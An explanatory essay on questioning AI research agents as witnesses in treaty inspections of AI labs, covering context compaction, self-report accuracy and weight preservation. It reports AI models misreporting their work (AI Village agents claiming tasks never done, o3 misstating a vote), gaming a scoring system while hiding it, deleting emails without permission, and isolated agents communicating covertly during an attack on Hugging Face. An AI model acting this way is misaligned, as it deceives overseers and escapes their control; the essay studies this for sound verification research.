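# Questioning AI research agents as witnesses in inspections of AI labs

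## Why inspectors might question AI research agents, and what has been proposed

Some AI governance researchers want governments to halt certain kinds of AI research until it can proceed safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts such an agreement in full, with the United States and China leading a coalition of states. The draft covers methods that make general-purpose AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods that spread training over many sites beyond the reach of monitors, and improvements in how AI chips are made or designed. An international technical body would decide which work may continue under supervision and which must stop, the latter being *restricted research*. The people such a body sends to check on a lab are *inspectors*.

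Labs would stay open, so inspectors would have reason to visit. A company could keep running its existing models for customers, and some of its permitted work might closely resemble prohibited work. An obvious way to find out what a lab has been doing is to ask the people who work there. Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, since its inspectors may interview operators when they look for undeclared nuclear material.

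Asking staff works only if they know the answer. Suppose a researcher gives an AI system a goal on Friday evening and reads a two-page summary on Monday morning. Over the weekend, the system runs two hundred experiments, three of which the agreement prohibits. If an inspector asks the researcher whether the lab did restricted research, she can say no in good faith. The inspector might then want to ask the system that ran the experiments.

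How much of a lab's work would look like that weekend depends on when an agreement takes effect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (June 2026) wrote that the leading companies were trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, that humans still mattered in the process, and that the balance between human and AI work would probably shift a lot within several years. He expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. By contrast, the draft agreement he had co-written seven months earlier described the systems of August 2025 as not obviously capable enough to advance AI much through their own work, and treated monitoring as easier for that reason.

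No record exists of an inspector questioning an AI system under a treaty. The closest event is an outside investigation of OpenAI's agents in August 2026, which followed a security incident.

### What a research agent is

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called *weights*. Training adjusts these hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers automatically, and nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand. Scher and colleagues add that the inner workings stay mostly opaque to the people who train the model, so nobody can say for certain why it made a particular choice. An inspector therefore cannot open the file and look up what the model has done. In most cases the file would hold no trace of it anyway, since running a model does not normally change its weights.

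To use a model, a lab loads the weights onto chips and starts an *instance*, a running copy that works on one task. A lab can run thousands of instances at once. Instances with the same weights are all the same model, just as copies of a program are the same program, but each one has access only to its own *context*. The context is a long text that holds the instance's instructions, the steps it has taken so far and the results of those steps. The operator usually puts a *system prompt* at the top of the context, with standing instructions such as "you work on the training team, do not touch the production servers".

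A *research agent* is an AI system of this kind that carries out research over many steps with the help of *tools*, such as a code editor and access to a cluster of chips. Suppose an employee asks an instance to find out whether a change to the lab's training code lets a model learn from less data. The instance reads the code, writes a modified version, submits a training job to the cluster, reads the results, decides that the learning rate was too high and tries again. Before many of these steps, it writes out its reasoning, called its *chain of thought*. The lab may save the context, outputs, reasoning and tool calls in a file called a *transcript*. The lab's *logs* consist of transcripts, job records, the history of code changes and records of chip use.

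The agent in this example wrote the code and saw the numbers, so at the time it knew the experiment more closely than any employee did. Whether any of that knowledge remains when the inspector arrives depends mostly on what the lab saved. Under the draft agreement, the technical body can also move the line between permitted and restricted research as conditions change, and the agent may never have received the current definition. "Did you test any change to the training algorithm after 1 March?" is therefore a better question than "Did you do restricted research?"

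### What verification proposals say about asking people

Nearly every list of ways to check an AI agreement includes interviews with staff. Most of the reasons for interviewing staff would also have to apply to AI systems for questioning those systems to make sense.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely separate layers of checking. Three use hardware: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel and national intelligence agencies. Unlike a whistleblower, an interviewee may reveal a violation unintentionally. Employees can agree on a false story, but they may struggle to tell it convincingly, and inspectors can look for inconsistencies between their accounts.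 Baker and colleagues see simplicity and precedent as advantages of interviews, but they are very uncertain whether accomplices can lie undetected. Better lie detection would help, but they decline to recommend developing it because of its potential for abuse. They also worry that an interview could leak trade or state secrets, and suggest limiting it to a narrow set of questions that both sides accept beforehand.

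Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more optimistic. They rate the feasibility of interviews as high and think governments could have them ready in under a year, while most technical methods need years of research. They also value interviews for their flexibility, because a person can tell an inspector whether the lab is honouring a loosely worded safety commitment, while a device on a chip can confirm a narrow claim about a computation. They say interviews should take place in neutral locations with guarantees of privacy and safety, which matters if the interviewee's own government is cheating.

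There is less agreement on who should ask the questions. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China conduct the interviews, and the researcher's home state may sit in to prevent misconduct. Another version of the text, *Article IX* from If Anyone Builds It, gives the interviews to the treaty's own body, the ISIA.

All of this depends on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. Baker and his co-authors counted the publicly credited contributors to several models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If each of *n* people who know about a violation has an independent chance *p* of revealing it, the chance that the secret holds is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* set at 1 percent for illustration, 10 insiders would keep the secret about 90 percent of the time, and 287 would keep it about 6 percent of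 the time. The model is crude, since not everyone credited on a project would know about a violation, and a careful violator would involve only a few people whom it had vetted and could watch.

Automation gives a violator that small circle without any effort. Baker and colleagues write that as AI systems take over engineering, a lab needs fewer people, and methods that depend on people weaken. They expect some humans to remain as leaders, data-centre staff and overseers of AI systems. Those people could still reveal that something was going on, but the technician who replaces failed chips is unlikely to know which algorithm was running on them. Scher goes further, arguing that a covert project needs both human experts and computing power until AI systems can do AI research, after which it needs only the computing power.

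If agents replace 277 of the 287 people, the lab is back at 90 percent, unless the agents also count as insiders who might talk. This is why questioning them is appealing. But the formula assumes that each insider decides independently whether to talk, and a thousand instances of one model share the same weights. Training that keeps one of them quiet will probably keep most of the others quiet too. A thousand agents might therefore be worth little more than a single witness trained by the lab.

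### What the proposals say about AI systems

Scher's paper is the broadest survey, with 28 mechanisms for verifying limits on AI research. Eight are for finding covert projects, twelve are for organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities, five are for checking how declared chips are used, and three are for stopping dangerous models and methods from spreading. The mechanisms for finding covert projects include interviews with researchers, search warrants, sting operations and polygraphs, though he notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs screen people reliably. For declared labs, which inspectors could simply enter, he thinks automated methods would work best.

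Two of those automated methods apply directly to agents. In AI-assisted code review, a screening system reads a lab's code, experiment logs and research documents and reports only findings that matter for compliance, so that inspectors need not see the trade secrets. In inference monitoring, software classifies all inputs and outputs of the models on the monitored chips, including tool use, and flags restricted research. If they work, both would catch much of what an agent does, but Scher describes several ways they might fail. A lab could disguise the work so that the classifier labels it harmless. The reviewing system could be incompetent or open to manipulation, and inspectors would need proof that the review happens every time. Inference also takes relatively few chips, so monitoring gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all of the relevant clusters.

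None of the 28 mechanisms has an inspector interview an AI system. The closest is having outside evaluators test models to detect unexplained gains in capability. These evaluators question a model to measure what it can do, and they draw their conclusions from its scores. The interviewees are likewise personnel in Baker and colleagues' six layers and in Scher and Thiergart's proposal. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full proposal for questioning research agents in an inspection, though the literature is young and scattered, so one may have gone unnoticed.

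Existing proposals cover parts of this idea. Scher and Thiergart propose that a trusted verifier hold the logs of any AI system that works on algorithms or chip development, covering both what the system did and what it observed. They guess this would take one to five years, with simple versions available sooner. An article in War on the Rocks describes a regime in which labs, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters must produce tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat asks for access to a site when the evidence suggests a breach. Both schemes would use the agent's records as evidence, but neither involves questioning the agent.

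This may be because an interview with an agent is most useful where it is hardest to trust. An inspector with complete and genuine transcripts has little need for the agent's account, except as a quick guide to the text. An inspector whose transcripts have gaps needs the account much more, but has much less to check it against. Someone designing a treaty might therefore reasonably work on the records first. However, interviews with staff have the same defect, and all of these proposals still include them because they take few resources and because questioning can expose a false story.

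There is also a legal and moral argument for including AI systems. Scher writes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer normative and legal objections than intensive monitoring of people, and the point extends fairly naturally to questioning. An inspector could ask an agent the same question in five hundred wordings, without a break, and read its chain of thought while it answers. Nobody would accept this treatment of a human researcher. Secrecy remains a concern, however. An agent's context may hold the lab's most valuable code, and a rival state could exploit a system willing to answer any question. The narrow list of questions that Baker and colleagues propose for staff would be at least as necessary for agents.

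### Witness, informant, assistant

An AI system could take part in an inspection in three ways that are easy to confuse. As a *witness*, it answers an inspector's questions about its own work. As an *informant*, it reports a suspected violation without being asked. As an *assistant*, it searches the lab's records for the inspectors. The literature describes the informant role in reasonable detail and sketches the assistant role.

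The idea of AI agents as informants first appears in a footnote, where Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty might require developers to train all automated AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. They concede that a violator could remove this training, but some person would have to do it, and that person might reveal it.

The 2026 post *AIs as Whistleblowers* develops the idea for misconduct inside AI companies in general, without considering a treaty. Reports would come from systems a company already uses for other work, such as research agents and the AI monitors that read other systems' logs, rather than from special-purpose spies. In the main example, an agent is assigned to speed up a training pipeline. While reading the infrastructure code, it opens a permissions file and finds that an outside account can access unreleased models. It traces the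 change to its own user, who has also turned off the alerts for unauthorised access and added an unexplained route for sending data out of the company. The agent reports this through an internal channel without telling the user.

Three arguments support the proposal. Agents and monitors can read file systems and internal messages, so they come across the evidence during their normal work. As agents take over research, human employees may no longer know it closely enough to blow the whistle, and those who do speak up suffer serious harm to their finances and careers. And if an agent tells only its user, the user may be the culprit or may tip the culprit off.

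The author also drafts instructions that a company could give its models. Under these instructions, a model should weigh how likely and how serious the misconduct is, whether it lacks context that only an employee would have, whether it can investigate further without alerting anyone, and how much time that would take from its task. In one worked case, an agent notices that someone has removed three test cases from a safety evaluation with the comment that they were unreliable. It checks the history, finds that two senior engineers approved the change and that better tests replaced the old ones, and files no report. In the other, an agent looks through a user's earlier sessions and finds requests to leave a failed evaluation out of an incident report, to soften the published description of a model's dangerous behaviour, and to prepare talking points for an outside audit that contradict the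 company's own data. The agent finishes its legitimate task, says nothing to the user and records the evidence in a workspace that the user cannot see. The second case resembles an inspection because the user is preparing to mislead outside auditors and the agent has seen the true figures.

The proposal acknowledges many limits. Companies have little commercial reason to deploy a system that may report them, so adoption might require regulation. Agents with too little context could overwhelm reviewers with false alarms. The proposal needs hidden workspaces and hidden reasoning to work against insiders, but these would also give a badly behaved model a place to scheme, so monitors must still be able to read both. A company could sabotage the reporting channel, and an employee could plant false evidence to ruin a colleague. Ordinary monitoring might catch most of the same misconduct anyway.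 Current practice also conflicts with the proposal, which quotes Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Opus 4.7 model. That documentation classes the whistleblowing-like acts seen in tests as unintended and advises against deployments that combine powerful tools with exposure to apparent evidence of serious institutional wrongdoing.

Internal reporting channels are also a problem under a treaty, because the violator may be the company itself or the state behind it. The channel then leads back to the people who ordered the work. The author recognises that such channels fail when misconduct reaches high enough, but leaves open when a model should go outside. The usual inducements for whistleblowers do not help much either. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that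 programmes do better when they pay people, protect them and let them report anonymously. The American securities regulator's programme, which Scher offers as a model, pays 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions it collects. Money, asylum and anonymity work on people who have something to gain or lose, whereas an agent's readiness to report comes mainly from its training, which is done by the lab. The draft agreement's own protections cover employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and "other persons", which does not obviously include AI systems.

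*AIs as Whistleblowers* distinguishes whistleblowing, which concerns what other people or systems did, from confession, in which a model reports its own misbehaviour. The two overlap in restricted research. If a manager tells an agent to test a prohibited training method and the agent does so, an honest account is partly a report on the manager and partly an admission by the agent, and an inspector would want both parts.

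She would also want to ask a second question. The post lists, among its unsolved problems, how someone who receives an AI system's report could ask follow-up questions. Answering them would make the informant a witness, but the post doesn't explore this further. When an informant stays silent, the inspector cannot tell whether the lab complied, the agent failed to notice a violation, or someone trained it to stop reporting. A witness has to give some answer, even if only a refusal, and the inspector can compare it with the logs, other instances' answers and staff accounts.

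AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection" as a low-tech alternative to chip-based schemes. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading labs, with broad physical access and read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. They could question employees, as inspectors do at banks and nuclear plants. To get through all the material, they might use the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trust, as assistants that read the data and pick out possible violations for human review. The proposal accepts the exposure of trade secrets, arguing that states can already steal most of them.

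In this plan, people answer questions and AI systems read documents. It matters whether those systems are the company's agents or outside ones. Outside agents can make mistakes, but the inspected lab has not shaped them. The company's agents are already running and know the codebase, but the lab trained them, writes their system prompts and operates the machines they run on. They may also be instances of the same model that did the research. An inspector who tells such an agent to search for prohibited experiments is in effect asking it about its own work, without having planned for the possibility that the lab prepared it for the question.

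## Which system would be questioned, and what it could remember

An inspector who asks to question "the agent that did the research" could mean any of four systems. The instance that did the work may still be running, with its context intact. If it has finished, the lab can start a new instance of the same model and give it the saved transcript. If nobody saved a transcript, the new instance might get only the agent's notes, or it might get nothing, in which case it is a *blank instance*. All four have the same weights but very different amounts of information about the work.

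Suppose an agreement bans research into new training algorithms. One part of a training algorithm is the *optimizer*, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. The *loss* measures how large those errors are. An employee tells a research agent to lower the loss on a benchmark by changing the optimizer, without naming the project or its purpose. For each attempt, the agent trains a small model on a fixed set of text and records the final loss. For two days it adjusts the settings of the existing optimizer, which the agreement allows. On the third day it writes a new update rule, which the agreement prohibits, and the new rule reaches the same loss as the existing optimizer with a fifth less computation.

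The inspector has five questions. What instructions did the agent receive? Did it write a new update rule or only adjust settings? How well did the rule work? Did anyone tell it to keep something out of the records? What was the work for?

| Witness | What it can know about its task and instructions | Source of its answers | Which of the five questions it could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance, context intact | The system prompt, the employee's instruction, and every step and result still in the context | Memory | Instructions, new rule, results, and any order about records; the purpose only as a guess |
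| New instance with the saved transcript | Whatever the lab saved and handed over | A reading of records | The same, if the transcript is complete and genuine |
| New instance with notes or memory files | What the agent or an employee thought worth writing down | A reading of a much shorter record, with guesses in the gaps | Probably the results, perhaps the new rule; rarely the exact instructions |
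| Blank instance | Nothing about this task, only what training left in the weights | A guess | None; it can only explain what optimizer research usually involves |

### Memory and records

A running instance has memory only in a limited sense. A language model computes each new word from its weights and the text in its context, with some randomness in the choice of words, and nothing else carries over from one step to the next. On the fifth day, the instance can describe the update rule it wrote on the third day because the text from that day is still in its context. A new instance of the same model with an exact and complete copy of that text would be in practically the same position.

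The lab has had time to alter the copy. Someone may have deleted a line of the system prompt, or kept the outputs and thrown away the chain of thought. The running instance's context is also on the lab's machines, but a lab that gets no warning of an inspection has less time to alter it. Proving that the interviewed model did the work is a separate problem, which depends on the lab's logs.

With the full text available, either witness could quote the employee's instruction word for word, show the code for the new rule and list the loss of every run. Neither could say what the work was for, because the employee didn't state it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a framework for investigating harm that involves agents, that a prompt may leave the user's intention unclear. The model might still offer a purpose, for instance because the benchmark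 uses the same text as the lab's main models. The inspector should therefore ask for the line of text behind each answer and treat any answer without one, however confident, as a guess.

Even an intact context is incomplete, because the software around a model controls what the model gets to see. Ezell and colleagues note that an agent may fail because it cannot see all the logs of the code it runs. If a training job prints ten thousand lines and the tool returns only the last hundred, the agent never sees the rest. For such cases, they recommend that developers keep activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools, and make them available to investigators on request.

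Outside investigators have already had to work from incomplete transcripts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its second report, METR noted that the material was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied a broader set of transcripts. A new instance that read only the earlier set would have had the same gaps as the investigators, and no memory to fill them.

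If investigators have to read the work from a transcript anyway, the original model may not be the best reader. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how well models predict their own behaviour, for example how often they give up a correct answer when a user pushes back. They gave twelve model configurations a record of their own past behaviour. The models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the measured rates, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 with the same records. The models also did no better with their own record than with another model's.

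These numbers are weak evidence of how accurately a model would answer the inspector's second question, because predicting how often a model will do something is harder than finding an update rule in a transcript. But they give no reason to think that a model has special insight into a text because it wrote it. If the agreement lets her, an inspector could give the transcript to a model that the lab did not train, and lose little. Even the original model could be wrong about hypothetical questions, such as whether it would have refused if the employee had mentioned the ban. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found that even frontier models can misjudge whether a small change to a prompt would change their own answer.

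### What long runs lose

A context can hold only a fixed number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and research can run for days. Before the text reaches the limit, agent software usually performs *compaction*, in which a model summarizes the work so far and the agent continues from the summary instead of the original text. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now a routine part of long runs, and agent systems trigger it well before the context is full. The instance that worked on the optimizer for five days may have gone through compaction many times, so even if it is still running, its context may no longer contain the full original text.

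*KVMem* (2026) puts the resulting problem in a line of mathematics. Write *C*(*H*) for the summary of a history *H*. Because a summary leaves things out, there can be two histories with

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂), although *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂.

Suppose that in *H*₁ the employee writes on the fourth day, "good, we need this for the autumn training run", and in *H*₂ she writes nothing. Compaction could reduce both histories to the same summary: "Goal: lower the benchmark loss. Variant 7 is best so far. Next: test it on a larger model." After that, the running instance cannot answer the question about purpose in either case, although in *H*₁ it once had the answer. It also cannot notice the gap, because, as *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out, errors in a summary cannot be detected from the compacted context alone.

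For some work, an agent that summarises its context is certain to lose information. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose tool tosses a coin and reports the outcome. If the summary has a fixed length, the agent will eventually lose some of the outcomes, and it loses more whenever it summarises an earlier summary. Records of dozens of failed optimizer variants are similar. An agent has little reason to keep them all, but an inspector may care about the ones it drops, because testing a prohibited method is a violation even if the method fails.

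Instructions are especially likely to be lost in compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls side constraints, which are instructions about how an agent does a task rather than its goal. In one experiment, the researchers told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until the user said so. Across 100 sessions, each with a compaction, the agent never deleted emails without permission before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the constraint.

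They then planted constraints in long conversations, tool-use sessions and research runs, and checked which ones survived. On average, the summaries kept 17 percent. GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest summariser in the test, kept between 6.7 and 98 percent, depending on the setting. In tool-use sessions, retention was about 90 percent at 10,000 tokens and fell as the sessions grew towards 100,000. The open models that did most of the summarising are much weaker than those a leading lab would use for research, so the average probably understates how much would survive in an inspection. They also tested a fairly simple remedy, in which a separate program extracted the constraints and added them to each summary, and more than 90 percent survived.

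This affects the inspector's fourth question most. An order such as "keep the new rule out of the shared code" is a side constraint. If compaction has removed it, the running instance may honestly but wrongly tell her that nobody gave it such an order. Conversely, a lab might tell the agent to stay within the agreement and only adjust existing settings, and the agent might write the new rule after the summary drops that instruction. The inspector could not tell from the instance's answers whether the lab had ever mentioned the agreement.

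Evidence from real coding sessions is less dramatic. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) covers 269 constraints and what the agents did after a compaction. When a constraint came up again, the agent broke it in 7 of 24 cases (29 percent) if the summary had dropped it and in 26 of 137 (19 percent) if the summary had kept it. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.28). But the comparison measures obedience, and an agent that has lost the text of a rule can still follow it by luck or habit, even though it could not quote the rule when questioned.

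Compaction removes text from an agent's context, but not necessarily from the disk. *You don't need long context* distinguishes between information an agent must have in its context and information it can look up when needed. If the lab logs every step before each compaction, a new instance that can search those logs may be able to report more about the work than the instance that did it. If the lab saves only the final context, the transcript is missing the same text that the running instance is missing. An inspector should ask early whether and when the software compacted the context, and whether the earlier text still exists.

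### Work split among several agents

Labs can also divide a job among many instances, so that each has only its own part in context. Suppose the employee gives the optimizer task to a coordinating agent, which starts four others. One searches published papers for ideas, and another turns a formula it receives into code. A third submits training jobs with names like "opt_v7" and reports whether they crashed, and the last draws charts of the loss. The agent that submitted the jobs can truthfully tell the inspector that it ran forty training jobs and does not know how they differed. The agent that wrote the code could describe the update rule but might not know that anyone ever trained a model with it.

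The coordinating agent is the best witness here, because it received the instruction, divided the work and read the results. But it does not know the purpose, because the employee never stated it. A larger project might have several levels of coordination, with the purpose written down only at the top or only in messages between people. An inspector would need to know which instance started which, so that she could trace a suspicious action up to the agent that asked for it. She could not infer bad intent from the split itself, because engineers also divide work this way to save time and keep each context short, and their records would look much the same as those of a lab that wanted ignorant witnesses.

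How much each agent knows also depends on whether it is in fact isolated from the others. METR reported that roughly 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face case were meant to be isolated from one another but found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. An inspector who relied on the official design would have assumed that each agent knew only its own task. The messages between agents may therefore be as important as their instructions, and a transcript that omits them would make an agent seem to know less than it did.

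### Notes and memory files

Some agents write notes to a file so that a later instance can take over. In the optimizer example, the file might contain "variant 7 reaches target loss with 20 percent less compute; unstable above batch size 512". A new instance could use this to answer the question about results, and an inspector who knows the subject might then ask what variant 7 was. If the notes don't say, the model may make up a plausible optimizer, because its training data described many. The wording of the answer wouldn't show which details came from the notes and which were made up, so the inspector should read the notes before the interview.

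The agent writes notes to help the next instance continue the work, so they may omit things an inspector wants to know, such as who ordered the work or what the employee said on the first day. These gaps need not be suspicious. But a lab could edit a two-page notes file much more easily and consistently than a transcript of several hundred pages. Even so, a notes file that matches the timestamps and code history would be a useful lead, since it could direct an inspector to the three experiments out of two hundred that matter.

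### What training leaves in the weights

A blank instance has only its weights, which contain no trace of the optimizer experiments. If a lab later trains a new model on its research agents' transcripts, some details might end up in that model's weights. But it would be a different model from the one that did the work, and it could not reliably tell whether a detail came from a real experiment or a paper.

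Training can, however, give a model dispositions that it can sometimes report. In the best-known experiment, *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* models (trained finished models further) on examples of a particular behaviour without ever describing the behaviour in words. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that had learned to make risky choices called itself risk-seeking when asked how it decides between two lotteries. The experiments also covered models that had learned to write insecure code. Plunkett and colleagues later gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini randomly chosen preferences over the attributes of their options. The models could then report accurately how much weight they gave each attribute, without seeing any of their own choices.

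In a follow-up, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether such reports stay accurate when training changes a model twice. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, which made the models harmful in unrelated conversations too. They then fine-tuned the models on correct versions of the same material to undo the damage. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' replies were and asked the models to rate themselves. Across 15 models, the self-ratings and the measured harmfulness put the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.79.

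The models' ratings of their own harmfulness matched their measured harmfulness less closely after corrective training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models that had learned wrong trivia scored 0.71 and rated themselves at 0.62. After the corrective training, they still scored 0.43 but rated themselves at only 0.14. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, which used the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Even so, a lab that retrained a model before an inspection might have changed the model's self-description more than its behaviour.

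Blandfort and Pawar are much more sceptical. When they gave models only a description of a situation and asked how often they would misbehave in it, the answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with measured behaviour. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but a question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted behaviour about as well, at 0.28. Questions about themselves also made the models understate harmful behaviour, and larger models were no better.

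The two results conflict less than they seem to. Vaugrante and colleagues compared whole models that training had changed drastically, and asked about broad traits such as good or evil. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model in which situations it would behave worse. A model may be able to report that training has changed its general character but not in which situations the change shows. An inspector would usually need to know the situations, for example whether the model behaves differently when someone asks about optimizers.

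Models also rarely reveal what training has taught them, though researchers can make them reveal more. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of variants of a base model, each with a known behaviour such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, to make any variant it was attached to describe its own behaviour. On variants not used to train the adapter, the share of correct descriptions rose with model size, from 37.7 percent at 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 percent at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed under 10 percent at every size.

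They also tried the adapter on a model that someone else had trained to exploit dozens of flaws in an automated scoring system while hiding this aim. Without the adapter, the model admitted 2 of 52 behaviours. With it, the model admitted 16 but never stated that it was chasing a high score, the aim behind all of them. An inspector might learn some of a system's habits in this way but not the aim that explains them.

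To use this method, inspectors would need access to the weights, the lab's chips and a version of the model from before the suspicious training. In two tests, the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22 to 8 percent and from 26 to 10 percent when the earlier version already had the behaviour. In one comparison, the adapter also led models with no habit of deliberately underperforming to falsely report something like it in 15.8 percent of answers. Even at best, the method provides evidence only about dispositions. A model's answers might reveal that training has made it avoid talking about optimizers, which would be a strong reason to search the logs, but they would not reveal that an instance wrote the new rule on the third day.

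### Keeping the witness available

A lab can make any of these witnesses unavailable by ending an instance and discarding its context, deleting transcripts and notes, or deleting the weights or refusing to run them. It might do each of these for ordinary reasons, since storage costs money and companies often replace their models.

Anthropic has made the most explicit promise to keep weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), it promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development, use and deployment, and to keep the recorded answers with the weights. It had already run a pilot with Claude Sonnet 3.6. Its stated reasons, none related to treaties, were safety risks from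 models that try to avoid shutdown, users who value particular models, research on older models, and models' possible welfare. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs".

The later *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, repeats the pledge to preserve model weights but excepts extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete them. It adds that the company will try to preserve the weights even if it ceases to exist. The exception could matter under an agreement, because if the authorities ordered a lab to destroy a prohibited model, they would also destroy a possible witness unless inspectors had already questioned the model or secured a copy.

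Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 and then announced, in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that it would keep the model available to paying users and, on request, to developers. It did not promise this for other models. Requests to most retired models still fail, according to the company's *Model deprecations* page for developers. On 14 April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4, and it stopped serving the model on 15 June. Under the pledge, Anthropic keeps the weights in storage, so an inspector would depend on the company to load them again.

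The Opus 3 interviews also suggest what a blank instance can contribute. The interviewers had to tell the model about its own deployment and how users had responded to it, and the model then commented on that information. Anthropic calls such interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's views, because the context, the model's confidence that the interaction is legitimate and its trust in the company can all bias the answers. They may still be good enough for learning the model's preferences, which was the company's aim. But an inspector who wants to know what happened in a particular week would have to give the model the facts she was trying to learn.

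The pledge therefore covers less than an inspection would need. It preserves weights and interview records, but does not mention transcripts, notes or the contexts of research agents. With the weights alone, an inspector could only question an instance with no memory of its earlier work. The pledge also leaves open how much internal use counts as "significant", and the model an inspector most wants to question may have had few users. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove that incident as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a pledge limited to public models would not cover it.

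An agreement could require labs to keep the weights of every model that has done AI research, together with the transcripts, for a fixed number of years. Anthropic calls preserving weights a low-cost step. It says it retires models because the cost of serving them to the public grows roughly in proportion to the number of models offered, but an inspection needs only a few instances for a few days. Transcripts from thousands of agents would take more work to keep and protect, because they contain the lab's trade secrets. A new instance could answer questions about the optimizer only if it had those transcripts.

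## How accurately models describe their own actions and reasons

Suppose the lab has kept all its records, and the inspector is questioning an instance that has the complete, genuine transcript of the optimizer work in its context. Even if nobody has trained or told the instance to mislead her, it may give her wrong answers about itself.

How likely that is depends on the question. She can ask what the agent was told, what it did, why it did it, and what it would have done if told otherwise. Its instructions and actions are in the context as text, so the model only has to find the right lines and repeat them. Reasons and hypothetical cases are harder. The transcript contains the employee's instruction and the code for the new update rule, but no account of the enormous computation that led from one to the other. To say why it wrote the rule, or whether it would have stopped if the employee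 had mentioned the ban, the model needs to know something about how it works that isn't in the transcript.

### Instructions and actions

Models make mistakes even when the correct answer is available to them. Many examples come from the AI Village, where AI agents with their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how 16 models behaved there over dozens to hundreds of hours. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported that it had sent outreach emails and set up landing pages for its online store, but a reader pointed out that it had done neither. It also claimed to have programmed a controller for wheeled robots, although it had run no tests and had no robot. When people asked OpenAI's o3 for the result of a vote on whether it should stay leader of the group, it reported a win without checking, though nine of the 13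 votes had gone against it.

Four Claude models also tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks, and most contained false claims. One charity, Heifer International, replied twice to their offer of a tool that checks who is eligible for benefits, rejecting it both times. Claude Opus 4.1 recorded the rejection in its memory file, next to another agent's claim that the charity had validated the tool. Although the memory file was part of every prompt the model received, its emails eventually claimed that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Tekofsky found no stated intention to lie in the model's chain of thought and suggests that it held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

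These agents were promoting a product rather than answering an inspector's questions, and Opus 4.1 might have answered correctly if someone had asked what the charity had replied. The models are also from 2025, and they differed a lot from one another. All seven emails that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote were accurate. But the Opus 4.1 case shows that a model can have the correct fact in its context and still state the opposite.

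Most of the errors overstated what the agents had achieved. In an inspection, such errors could make a lab look guilty. For example, an agent might say it had tested the new update rule on a larger model when it had only planned to, and the inspector might take this as an admission.

The Village also shows how an invented detail can later be mistaken for a fact. When o3 lacks a piece of information, such as an account name, it often makes up a plausible placeholder. After the software compresses its memory, o3 treats the placeholder as real. Tekofsky compared the models and found that o3 did this far more than the others. In the optimizer example, an agent might put a made-up loss in a results table until the real run finishes. If compaction drops the word "placeholder", the running instance and any new instance that reads its notes will report the number in good faith. The job records would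 show that no such run took place.

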